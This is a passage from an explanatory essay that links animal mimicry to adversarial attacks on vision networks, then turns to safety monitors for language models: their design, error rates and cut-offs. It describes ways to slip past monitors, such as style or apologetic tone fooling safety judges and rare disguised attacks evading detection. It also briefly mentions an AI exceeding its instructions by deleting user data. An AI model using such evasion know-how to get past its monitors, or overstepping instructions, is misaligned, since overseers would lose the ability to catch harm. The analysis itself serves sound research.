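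Unlike the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated, the filter does more than make the attacker's calculations harder, at least for black pixels. An attack that changes each black pixel by at most 0.2 cannot get a change of more than 0.01 through the filter, however it is chosen. But an attacker can instead make larger changes to fewer pixels.

Rademaker and colleagues tried this against a network protected by the filter and by a second step that averaged neighbouring pixels. They turned pixels fully on or off, starting with the most influential, until the network's classification changed. The attacks succeeded, but the altered digits had become hard for people to read too. A 0 that the network classified as a 1 tended to look like the Greek letter φ. They compare such digits to the antagonists just below a T cell's threshold, which are ambiguous to the cell and can weakly activate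 it. The appendix to the preprint, *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, weakens this comparison, because it shows that the team chose digits that took many changes as the published examples, counting 20 as enough, and set aside cases where one pixel was sufficient as uninformative.

### Are people and monkeys open to such attacks?

Nobody can run a gradient-sign attack on a person. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) explains that human responses vary, depend on what came before, and provide no gradient. Researchers instead show people pictures designed to deceive networks.

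In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks, with a layer in front that blurred the outer parts of each picture as the eye does. For example, they altered photographs of cats to make the networks answer "dog". They changed each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 255. The change was noticeable, but people with unlimited time generally still gave the right answer. In the experiment, 38 volunteers saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two labels.

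Any disturbance could make a briefly seen picture harder to recognise, so the control pictures had the same pattern upside down. The inverted pattern had almost no effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the pattern was upright. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who reported the data again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the difference at 0.66 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points. Most volunteers saw more than one pair of categories, and accuracy was lower with the upright pattern in only 61 of the 91 comparisons.

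In another test, the volunteers had to choose between two incorrect labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attack's target label more often than chance, which blurring or clutter alone would not explain.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 on the same scale. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. In the most careful experiment, people saw the same pair with two different questions, and their preference changed with the question. At the smallest change, they chose as the attack predicted 52 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for a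 network not used to design the pictures.

This is a bias in a forced choice, and people who saw a single altered picture rarely got its category wrong. People also don't always agree with networks about stranger images. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess which labels a machine had given to adversarial images, including some that looked like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to near chance.

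Changes designed with networks trained to resist attacks can have much larger effects on people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that, at a fixed limit on the total change to a picture, such changes led about 90 per cent of people's answers to no longer name the original category. Changes designed with ordinary networks had very little effect. Fairly small changes can therefore mislead people, but mostly not the ones that deceive ordinary networks. Image quality also matters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that common attacks often misled people too when the pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs.

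Training a network to resist attacks does not make it classify as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used pairs of networks, drawn from four attack-resistant ones, to generate 1,008 images on which the two networks in a pair gave opposite answers. They then asked 60 people to choose between those answers. Each network agreed with people about half the time, and none was clearly closer to people than the rest. The average had to be close to 50 per cent, because anyone who disagreed with one network in a pair agreed with the other. Better evidence comes from 17 other resistant networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with a given person 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

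There is less evidence from other animals, and it comes from monkeys. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fitted a network to face-sensitive neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures. The changes influenced both monkeys and people as predicted, but were easy to see. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) cites evidence that neurons in the same part of the primate brain tolerate adversarial changes about as well as networks trained to resist them.

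### Which receivers the match describes

The match between cells and networks has been derived for one class of decision model, in which many weak signals feed into one score, and it applies to any receiver that works this way. For example, a spammer could fool a filter that averaged the scores of all the words in a message by hiding a few incriminating words among hundreds of bland ones. If the developers made the filter ignore bland words, the spammer would need a smaller number of strongly innocent ones, much as an antagonist has to bind for longer when a cell has more proofreading steps.

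The derivation does not show that a bird is such a receiver when it looks at a hoverfly. The features that protected insects in the experiments with pigeons and chicks were few and conspicuous, such as yellow markings and strong contrast. People see them too. A hurried bird might be more like Elsayed and colleagues' volunteers, but even they were only slightly more likely to make a mistake.

An experiment with birds could test for the effect directly. Researchers would train several networks to predict the choices of trained great tits, then use the networks to design a faint pattern that makes them rate a printed fly as more wasp-like. Other printed flies would carry the same pattern upside down. If the birds avoided flies with the upright pattern more than flies with the inverted one, they would be vulnerable to the kind of attack that deceives networks. Biologists would still have to find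 such patterns on living insects to show that mimics exploit this weakness.

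## Road signs and cameras: which features deployed vision systems over-rely on

Features in plain view, such as an animal's skin or the grass it stands on, can mislead a vision system even without a faint calculated pattern. If the hypothesis from the hoverflies also applies to vision systems, they will rely too heavily on any feature that is salient to them and was enough to separate the classes in training. Researchers have examined several such features and have argued longest about texture.

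### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one with the matching shape 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22 per cent of the time.

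Texture was nearly enough for the training task, as the hypothesis requires. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that processes a picture only in squares of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline. Its top five predictions included the right class for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93 per cent for ResNet-50.

They then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81 per cent of the time, so the design can learn shape, but ordinary training photographs do not require it. This network classified only 60 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of picture and finishing with ordinary ones removed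 this loss of accuracy.

A forced choice between two features shows which one a network favours, but not how much it relies on either. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object that the texture in the conflict pictures covered the background, and that people answered by clicking outline icons. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about the background. Masking the background texture moved ordinary networks' scores towards shape about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

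Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. Shuffling nine large pieces mainly destroys the outline, while shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. The table includes CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

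| Change to the picture | Accuracy kept by people | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| 9 pieces shuffled | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| 36 pieces shuffled | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic network relies mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this. But they did not suppress the features equally. By their measures, smoothing left about half the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces of the image left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger smoothing filter might have reduced the network's performance more. When the researchers suppressed two features at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. The networks evidently use both shape and texture.

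Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that the old conflict pictures were often hard to recognise. With all 1,000 classes available, networks assigned 4 per cent of the pictures to the shape's class and 21 per cent to the texture's. Kim and colleagues made cleaner pictures that show either a shape or a texture, and ResNet-50 had almost no preference between the two on these. However, they used some classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and others that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The test therefore shows that a network can use each feature where it is informative, but not which one it would follow if the two conflicted on a single object.

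*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) returned to conflict pictures and again found that standard networks classified them more by texture than by shape. The studies disagree partly because they test different things. The conflict test is more relevant to disguising an object by repainting it, because the repainted object has its old shape and a new surface.

The best support for the role of training comes from Burgert and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical and satellite images. The medical networks depended more on colour, except those for chest X-rays, which have none. The satellite networks depended more on texture, probably because fields and housing estates differ in surface pattern more than in outline. The same design therefore relied on different features depending on which ones separated the classes.

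### Backgrounds and usual company

An image's background can also indicate the object's class. *Noise or Signal* (2020) showed that classifiers could often identify the class from the background alone, and that they made mistakes when the background came from another class.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how the effect grows as the mismatch gets worse. They cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted in other objects that varied in how closely they were related to the originals. As the relation became more distant, accuracy fell steadily in all 35 networks, by about 9 to 19 percentage points in total. They also tested six of the networks on the filled-in backgrounds alone. These networks still named the missing object 13 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

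Bersch and colleagues measured how closely two classes are related by comparing the weights that trained networks give them. This risks circularity, because the measure comes from the same kind of network they were testing. They found the same decline with measures from several separately trained vision networks, but not with measures based on the meanings of words. A designer therefore could not reliably predict from meaning alone which backgrounds cause trouble.

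Accuracy even rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, more often in human surroundings than in natural ones. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. This explanation would fit the hypothesis, but they did not test it.

Other objects in the picture matter as well. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical a pair of objects is with the formula

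NPMI = log[*p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) × *p*(*j*))] / −log *p*(*i*, *j*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of photographs that contain object *i*, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share that contain both objects. The result is 1 for two objects that always appear together, 0 for two that appear together as often as they would by chance, and negative for two that appear together less often than that. If two objects each appear in 1 per cent of photographs, and together in 0.5 per cent, the result is 0.74.

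Five kinds of vision system scored 5 to 11 points lower on real photographs of objects beside things they rarely appear with. Larger networks had smaller gaps, but more training data did not help. The gap does not prove that the unusual pairings caused the errors, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes the same point about unusual backgrounds. A skateboard next to a cat, for example, may also be smaller or darker than one under a person's feet. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 artificial scenes with planned layouts, and the gap appeared there too. They kept a scene only if another network could find every intended object, which probably removed some of the hardest scenes.

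They also tried to fix the problem by pasting objects that rarely appear together into the training images. This narrowed the gap by up to 23 points on artificial scenes, but by at most 1.6 points on real photographs. Misleading examples did reduce reliance on a feature, as the hypothesis predicts, but they had little effect on real photographs, where it matters most.

How much a system depends on context also varies with the test. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that changing the background lowered the scores of classifiers built on image generators by 15 to 19 points, but lowered the score of OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, by only about 2. But OpenCLIP had the largest gap in the test that showed objects alongside things they rarely appear with.

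### Systems that answer in words

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, depend less on texture than ResNet-50 does. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that these models classified pictures with conflicting shape and texture by shape 53 to 74 per cent of the time. But they can also rely too heavily on context. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one that reported an absent object in 56 to 65 per cent of pictures that contained only the object's usual context.

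Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures, each showing a familiar thing once as normal and once with the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen systems, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, counted correctly in 92 per cent of the normal pictures and 50 per cent of the altered ones. In over three-quarters of the errors on altered pictures, the systems gave the usual number. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 97.5 per cent of the altered pictures, though using the majority hides individual slips.

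The hypothesis predicts this kind of error. Nearly every rabbit in the training pictures has two ears, so recognising the rabbit was enough to answer the question. The systems also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed but only 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added. Bain and colleagues suspected a similar weakness in their pigeons.

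Warning the systems that some pictures were altered raised their accuracy by about 4 points, as did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Letting four of the systems reason before answering helped about as much. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that even when the output was wrong, the networks' internal activity partly contained the right answer, much as a bird can see a fly's antennae without using them to identify the fly.

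Earlier systems did even worse on a similar test. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports that five of them averaged 17 per cent, and that masking the background added 21 points. The two sets of pictures are too different for the scores to measure progress.

More varied training can help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading association from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. The best of 15 systems answered only 37 per cent correctly, partly because the test was built from questions GPT-4o had already failed. Training on artificial examples of such associations raised accuracy to 78 per cent, and the improvement seemed to extend to associations not included in the training.

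The effect of words written across a picture is harder to explain with the hypothesis. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) overlaid photographs of one object with the name of another and asked which option best described the image. People chose the object in the photograph 67.5 per cent of the time. Across the Qwen3.5 family of models, the figure ranged from 29 to 97 per cent depending on model size. The hypothesis does not explain why models in the same family differ so much.

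The four systems reported in detail complied at least 96 per cent of the time when the question asked specifically for the object or for the text, so they had detected both and could use either. When one picture partly covered another and the question asked for the front or the back one, the same systems complied only 54 to 76 per cent of the time.

### Faint features that carry real information

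Texture, backgrounds and written words are all visible to people. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks also learn from features that people cannot see, in an experiment that Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses at length. It worked as follows:

1. They took a photograph of, say, a dog and altered it faintly until a network labelled it a cat.
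2. They stored it with the label "cat", although people still saw a dog.
3. They did the same for a whole training set and trained a new network on nothing else.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

The labels in this training set look wrong to a person, but the new network classified 63 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. In a stricter version, all the images in each class were given the label of one other class, so the visible object always indicated the wrong class. The network still got 44 per cent right, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. It must have learned from the faint alterations, which therefore contained something also found in ordinary photographs of cats.

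This helps explain why an attack designed on one network often works on another, since both may have learned the same faint features. When Ilyas and colleagues removed these features from the training pictures, the networks they trained resisted attacks better but classified ordinary photographs less accurately.

Buckner reports that sceptics who examined the work ended up replicating and extending it. However, in one of the replies, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Some attacks therefore exploit faults in a network rather than real information.

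Buckner connects the faint features with a puzzle set by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald found so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. The puzzle is why we expect the next emerald to be green when the evidence fits both words equally well. Willard Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that had served our ancestors well. A network has no such ancestry, and it may learn features that seem as unnatural to us as grue but keep predicting correctly.

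In Buckner's view, such features may be artefacts, like the lens flare in a photograph, rather than true signals or noise. A flare shows where the light source is, but the camera produces it and it is not part of the scene. Buckner also gives the main objection to dismissing faint features in this way, which is that some birds see real colours that humans cannot. He proposes looking for the same feature with very different methods, and checking whether changing the feature changes the thing it is supposed to belong to.

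The second check is too strict for a receiver that has to deal with mimics. Painting yellow bands on a fly does not give it a sting, but a bird still benefits from treating the bands as a warning while wasps are common. How easily someone else can produce the feature matters more to the receiver. A faint pattern that a computer can add to any picture is therefore unreliable, whether it is an artefact or a real property of cats.

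### Patches and exaggerated signals

An adversarial patch changes a small part of a picture a great deal. Its designer usually starts with an arbitrary pattern and adjusts it until it raises the network's score for a chosen class across many pictures, positions and lighting conditions. The pattern then works when printed and held in front of a camera. Buckner describes patterned glasses that made face recognition software identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 per cent of the time, and stop signs with stickers that a network classified as yield signs. The original tests of the signs used research classifiers, although Buckner writes as though automated cars had driven through them.

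Only the vision system identifies the man in the glasses as Milla Jovovich, so the glasses are more like a supernormal stimulus than a cuckoo's egg. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated signal that works better than the real thing. Herring gull chicks peck at a parent's bill to get food, and Tinbergen and Perdeck found in 1950 that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of the head.

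The orchid mantis, a pink and white insect that eats pollinators, may attract them with an exaggerated signal. In *Pollinator Deception in the Orchid Mantis* (2014), O'Hanlon, Holwell and Herberstein found in field experiments that mantises attracted more wild pollinators than flowers did. They also calculated that bees could not tell the mantis's colour from that of local flowers. If so, its colour was not exaggerated, and something else, such as its size, must have made it more attractive.

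When a classifier scores an image by adding up evidence, an exaggerated feature can score higher than a typical one. If a typical stop sign gets 10 points for being red, a larger or redder area may get 15, with no points deducted for being unlike any real sign. Laan and de Polavieja's simulated birds similarly developed colours absent from the training pictures.

In *Out of the Black Box*, Ouarti and Carmona (2018) give some evidence that repeated features add up in a classifier's score. They cut small pieces from pictures of objects and pasted copies of the same piece onto a black background. In all eight networks, adding copies raised the object's score in some positions and lowered it in others. But they chose each position because it raised the score, and they compared several copies with one copy, not with the whole object. A supernormal stimulus must produce a stronger response than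 the original, so to show that a patch is one, a researcher would compare its score with the scores of real photographs of the same class.

Copying an animal's pattern can also fool a classifier without any calculation of what the pattern should be. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bio-Inspired Adversarial Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, painted flapping-wing robots with butterfly patterns and filmed them in flight. They trained a network on nine classes, including butterflies and robots, each time holding back one robot's video for the test. The network labelled an orange and black robot a butterfly in 233 of 240 frames, but it correctly labelled a mostly black one, also painted to resemble a butterfly, as a robot in 195 of 203.

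The frames of one video are nearly identical, so this amounts to one success and one failure. The success may be explained by the fact that the only robots in that round of training were black or white, so an orange wing was enough to indicate a butterfly. A third robot complicates this explanation. It had its original white wings with only a few black dots added, yet the network labelled it a butterfly in 69 per cent of frames.

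### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers keep attacking the network as it learns and give it the altered pictures with their correct labels. Networks trained this way are still far from secure. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported a record 74 per cent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures in 2024, when the best networks got nearly all unaltered ones right. It predicted that larger networks and more data would raise accuracy on attacked pictures to about 90 per cent at most, roughly where human accuracy on such pictures levels off.

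Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, as expected if it reduces a network's use of faint but informative features. Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained networks with an ordinary one and found that they made no more use of either of two visible features, shape and texture. Adversarial training also protects best against the kind of attack that developers used during training. A network trained to resist faint changes all over a picture may still fail when someone adds a patch or changes the background.

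### Tests on commercial cars

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85. A newer version of the camera did not make this mistake in limited tests.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not carry over to others. The overall success rate was much lower than in tests on academic networks.

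Researchers think it is hard to hide a sign from commercial systems partly because these systems remember a sign's location once they have detected it. Suppose a car takes 20 pictures as it approaches, and stickers hide the sign in 90 per cent of them. If each picture were an independent trial, the sign would stay hidden in all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. Memory helps a fake sign, which needs to be detected only once. On the same assumption, a fake that works in 10 per cent of pictures would succeed 88 per cent of the time. Successive pictures are very alike, so the real differences will be smaller, but an attacker should still find it easier to add a sign than to hide one.

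### Scoring the mimicry account

The table compares these results with the hypothesis.

| Feature | Was it enough in training? | Does the hypothesis predict the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Largely, on ImageNet | Yes, when texture and shape conflict |
| Local shape | Not measured separately | No, it emerged only from testing |
| Background and company | Sometimes | Yes, but the cure barely worked on real photographs |
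| Usual number of parts | Nearly always | Yes |
| Written words | Unclear | No, closely related systems differ widely |
| Faint patterns | Partly | Only with a ranking of salience made for networks |
| Patches | No, the pattern was not in the training | No |

Most of the successes come from the training contrast. Researchers could measure whether a feature was sufficient before they looked for failures, for example by testing a network on backgrounds alone. Salience accounts for far fewer of the successes. Gavrikov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which features that were easy to extract suppressed harder but more predictive ones, much like overshadowing in birds. But the studies of texture, backgrounds and counting did not rank features by how quickly an untrained network learns them, so they cannot show that salience, rather than sufficiency, caused the errors.

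Road signs give mixed support to the hypothesis that vision systems over-rely on the features that distinguish one sign from another. All American speed limit signs have the same shape and colours, so a network can tell them apart only by the digits, and a strip of tape on one digit was enough to cause an error. A stop sign differs from other signs in its red colour and octagonal outline, so the hypothesis suggests that an attacker would disguise one of these. However, the stickers that fooled the research classifiers left both largely intact.

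## Monitor models: rare attacks and costly false alarms

Testers can show an image network equal numbers of images from every class, but almost all the requests a deployed monitor model receives are harmless, and it has to detect the few harmful ones.

### What monitors screen and who pays for their mistakes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of language models, describes a typical arrangement. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower language model trained to reason about safety checks the answer and blocks it if it falls into a forbidden category. In the two more capable members of the family, additional classifiers called probes monitor the network's internal activity as it writes. If a probe detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until another check clears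 it. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the network has already done most of the computing.

Other monitors watch the AI system instead of the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that checks the system's written reasoning and actions for signs that the system is exceeding its instructions, for instance by deleting data the user wanted to keep. This monitor can stop a conversation, but it runs while the system is working, so some harm may happen before it does.

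A bird suffers from its own mistakes, through stings and missed meals, whereas a monitor's mistakes harm other people. False alarms harm honest users, and missed attacks harm their victims, who may never have used the chatbot. Both kinds of mistake also affect the developer who sets the cut-off, but less directly, through lost customers or official disapproval. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, after Amazon researchers found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for almost three weeks, although the company's tests found that less capable systems could spot the same software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

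The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the block. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, an older language model answers it instead, so an honest user still gets a response. By the threshold rule, less harmful false alarms justify a lower cut-off. Anthropic deliberately set the cut-off low enough to block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin. The Hacker News (2026) reports that under 5 per cent of sessions switch to the older model, including those with real attacks. For the later Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, Anthropic again chose a wide margin, but it reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

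### Published error rates

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that that version cut the success rate of test attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

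The second version, described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries in a month of real traffic, again including any real attacks. Comparing 0.05 with 0.38 overstates the progress, because the team's own build of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. The clearer gain is in efficiency, since the new system adds about 1 per cent to the computing required.

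The newer design may also be harder to defeat. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. But the difference could be luck, because at the older rate that many attempts would reveal only about four weaknesses on average, and one or none about one time in nine.

Google DeepMind and the company Reflection AI have published results for probes meant to detect assistance with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports on research that informed the probes now protecting Google's chatbot. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with a memory, which takes what came before into account when scoring each word fragment.

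| Monitor | Harm caught | Harmless or ordinary use flagged | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | 95% of attacks that would otherwise have worked | 0.38% of conversations | 23.7% more computing |
| Anthropic, second version | All but one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of queries | About 1% more computing |
| Google DeepMind probe | 91% of short attack requests | 0.7% of coding requests | Under a ten-thousandth of a language model doing the same job |
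| Reflection AI probe | 93% of harmful passages | 0.56% of coding sessions | 0.6% less output, with one extra processor for every four |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | 95% in biology, 81% in cybersecurity | – | – |

The rows don't form a ranking, because each developer wrote its own test, OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, and the units differ. If a monitor wrongly flags one step in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about one in ten sessions of 100 steps. Alfano and colleagues set their cut-off by the share of whole sessions flagged, because one false alarm can spoil hours of honest work.

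A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI systems for biological risks, measured both. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 1 per cent for Sol. Gupta and Tanwisuth used a formula for chatbots' refusals that measures how well a system separates the two kinds of request. It gives a distance *d* of 2.6 for Astra and 2.7 for Sol. On this test, the newer system was more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

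OpenAI's own biology test, which leaves out the monitors, had a different result. Safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3 to 99.8 per cent, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 98.9 to 97.8 per cent. That raises *d* from 3.9 to 4.9, but a few different answers would change *d* a lot because the shares are so close to 100 per cent.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor gives every request a score. Harmless requests and attacks form bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. There are 10,000 harmless requests for each attack, and missing an attack is 1,000 times as costly as flagging a harmless request. The threshold rule that applied to birds and wasps then has the monitor flag a request when its score is at least 10,000/1,000 = 10 times as typical of attacks as of harmless requests. The cut-off is

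3/2 + ln(10)/3 = 2.27

standard deviations above the average harmless request. The monitor catches 77 per cent of attacks, flags 1.2 per cent of harmless requests, and raises about 150 false alarms for every true one. The table shows what happens to the best cut-off when only the rarity of attacks changes.

| Harmless requests per attack | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per attack caught |
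|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 6.7% | 72 |
| 10,000 | 77% | 1.2% | 150 |
| 100,000 | 49% | 0.12% | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 21% | 0.007% | 340 |

A monitor can be well worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, letting everything through results in a loss of 1,000 units per attack. In the second row, the monitor reduces this to about 350 units, of which 117 come from false alarms and the rest from missed attacks.

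The attacks are the same in every row. They get through more often in the lower rows only because they are rarer, and the worst-disguised attacks gain most in proportion. A poorly disguised attack, whose typical score is four standard deviations from the harmless average, gets through 0.6 per cent of the time at the first cut-off, 4 per cent at the second and 17 per cent at the third. For a well-disguised attack, at one standard deviation, the figures are 69, 90 and 98 per cent. When attacks are rare, then, even a disguise that the monitor detects quite well can get through more often. This effect is offset if misses are worse relative to false alarms. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off for the second row would move back to that of the first.

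These numbers are made up but not far from practice. Kramár and colleagues chose their cut-off by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate, the same ratio as in the example, because attacks are so rare. A gap of three standard deviations is a little generous for hard cases. The Reflection AI probe caught 78.7 per cent of 1,000 harmful requests and flagged 5.7 per cent of 750 harmless security requests, which gives a *d* of about 2.4.

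A monitor's score is also easy to misread. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and harmless passages equal weight in training, so their network behaves as if the two were equally common. Ideally, a score of 50 per cent then means only that a passage is as typical of harmful text as of harmless text. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the chance that a passage with this score is part of an attack is still about one in 10,000. The best cut-off in the example corresponds to a score of 91 per cent, and a request that just reaches it has about one chance in 1,000 of being an attack. Alfano and colleagues avoided this error by setting their cut-offs on separate data.

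### Alarming words and reassuring tones

False alarms fall most heavily on security staff and students, whose honest questions attackers imitate. The Google DeepMind probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding requests but 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that Kramár and colleagues instructed to do the same job, the figures were 0.3 and 14 per cent. The Reflection AI probe also flagged security requests about ten times as often as coding sessions.

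This gap could mean that the monitors react to the subject, but it does not prove it. A harmless question about a break-in resembles an attack more than a question about web design does, so even a monitor that used every feature well would flag more of the break-in questions. The Google probe's training included harmless questions of this kind, but when the team chose the cut-off, it gave false alarms on them only one twenty-fifth of the weight of false alarms on ordinary requests. The team had therefore decided to accept some of the 6.7 per cent.

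A better test uses harmless requests that contain the same alarming words as an attack. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such requests for *XSTest*, including questions about how to "kill" a computer program. Llama 2, a chatbot from Meta, refused more than a third of them outright, which the team blamed on an over-reliance on certain words. The hoverfly hypothesis predicts this. If most training requests that contain "kill" are harmful, the word is salient and nearly sufficient to identify a harmful request. However, Llama 2 was judging its own answers, so the result applies to separate monitors only by analogy, and Llama 2 is now an old system.

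In August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifiers, which cut the number of biology requests passed to an older system by about 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says users should notice the change mostly in everyday health and educational questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* had earlier reported that interference from the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93 to 56 per cent. The old classifiers evidently flagged a lot of harmless science. Without detection rates from before and after the change, it is unclear whether the new classifiers recognise danger better or just have a higher cut-off for flagging a request.

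Monitors can also miss harm because of surface cues. Many are language models that judge text, and such judges are sensitive to style. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that they tended to prefer longer answers even when the extra text was only repetition. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a safety judge passed as safe by up to 24 percentage points. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer, and found that an apologetic tone alone could shift the preference by up to 98 per cent. The two safety studies changed the style of the answers but not the harm in them, so they are stronger evidence of a shortcut than the uneven false alarms are.

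### A cheap look, then a careful one

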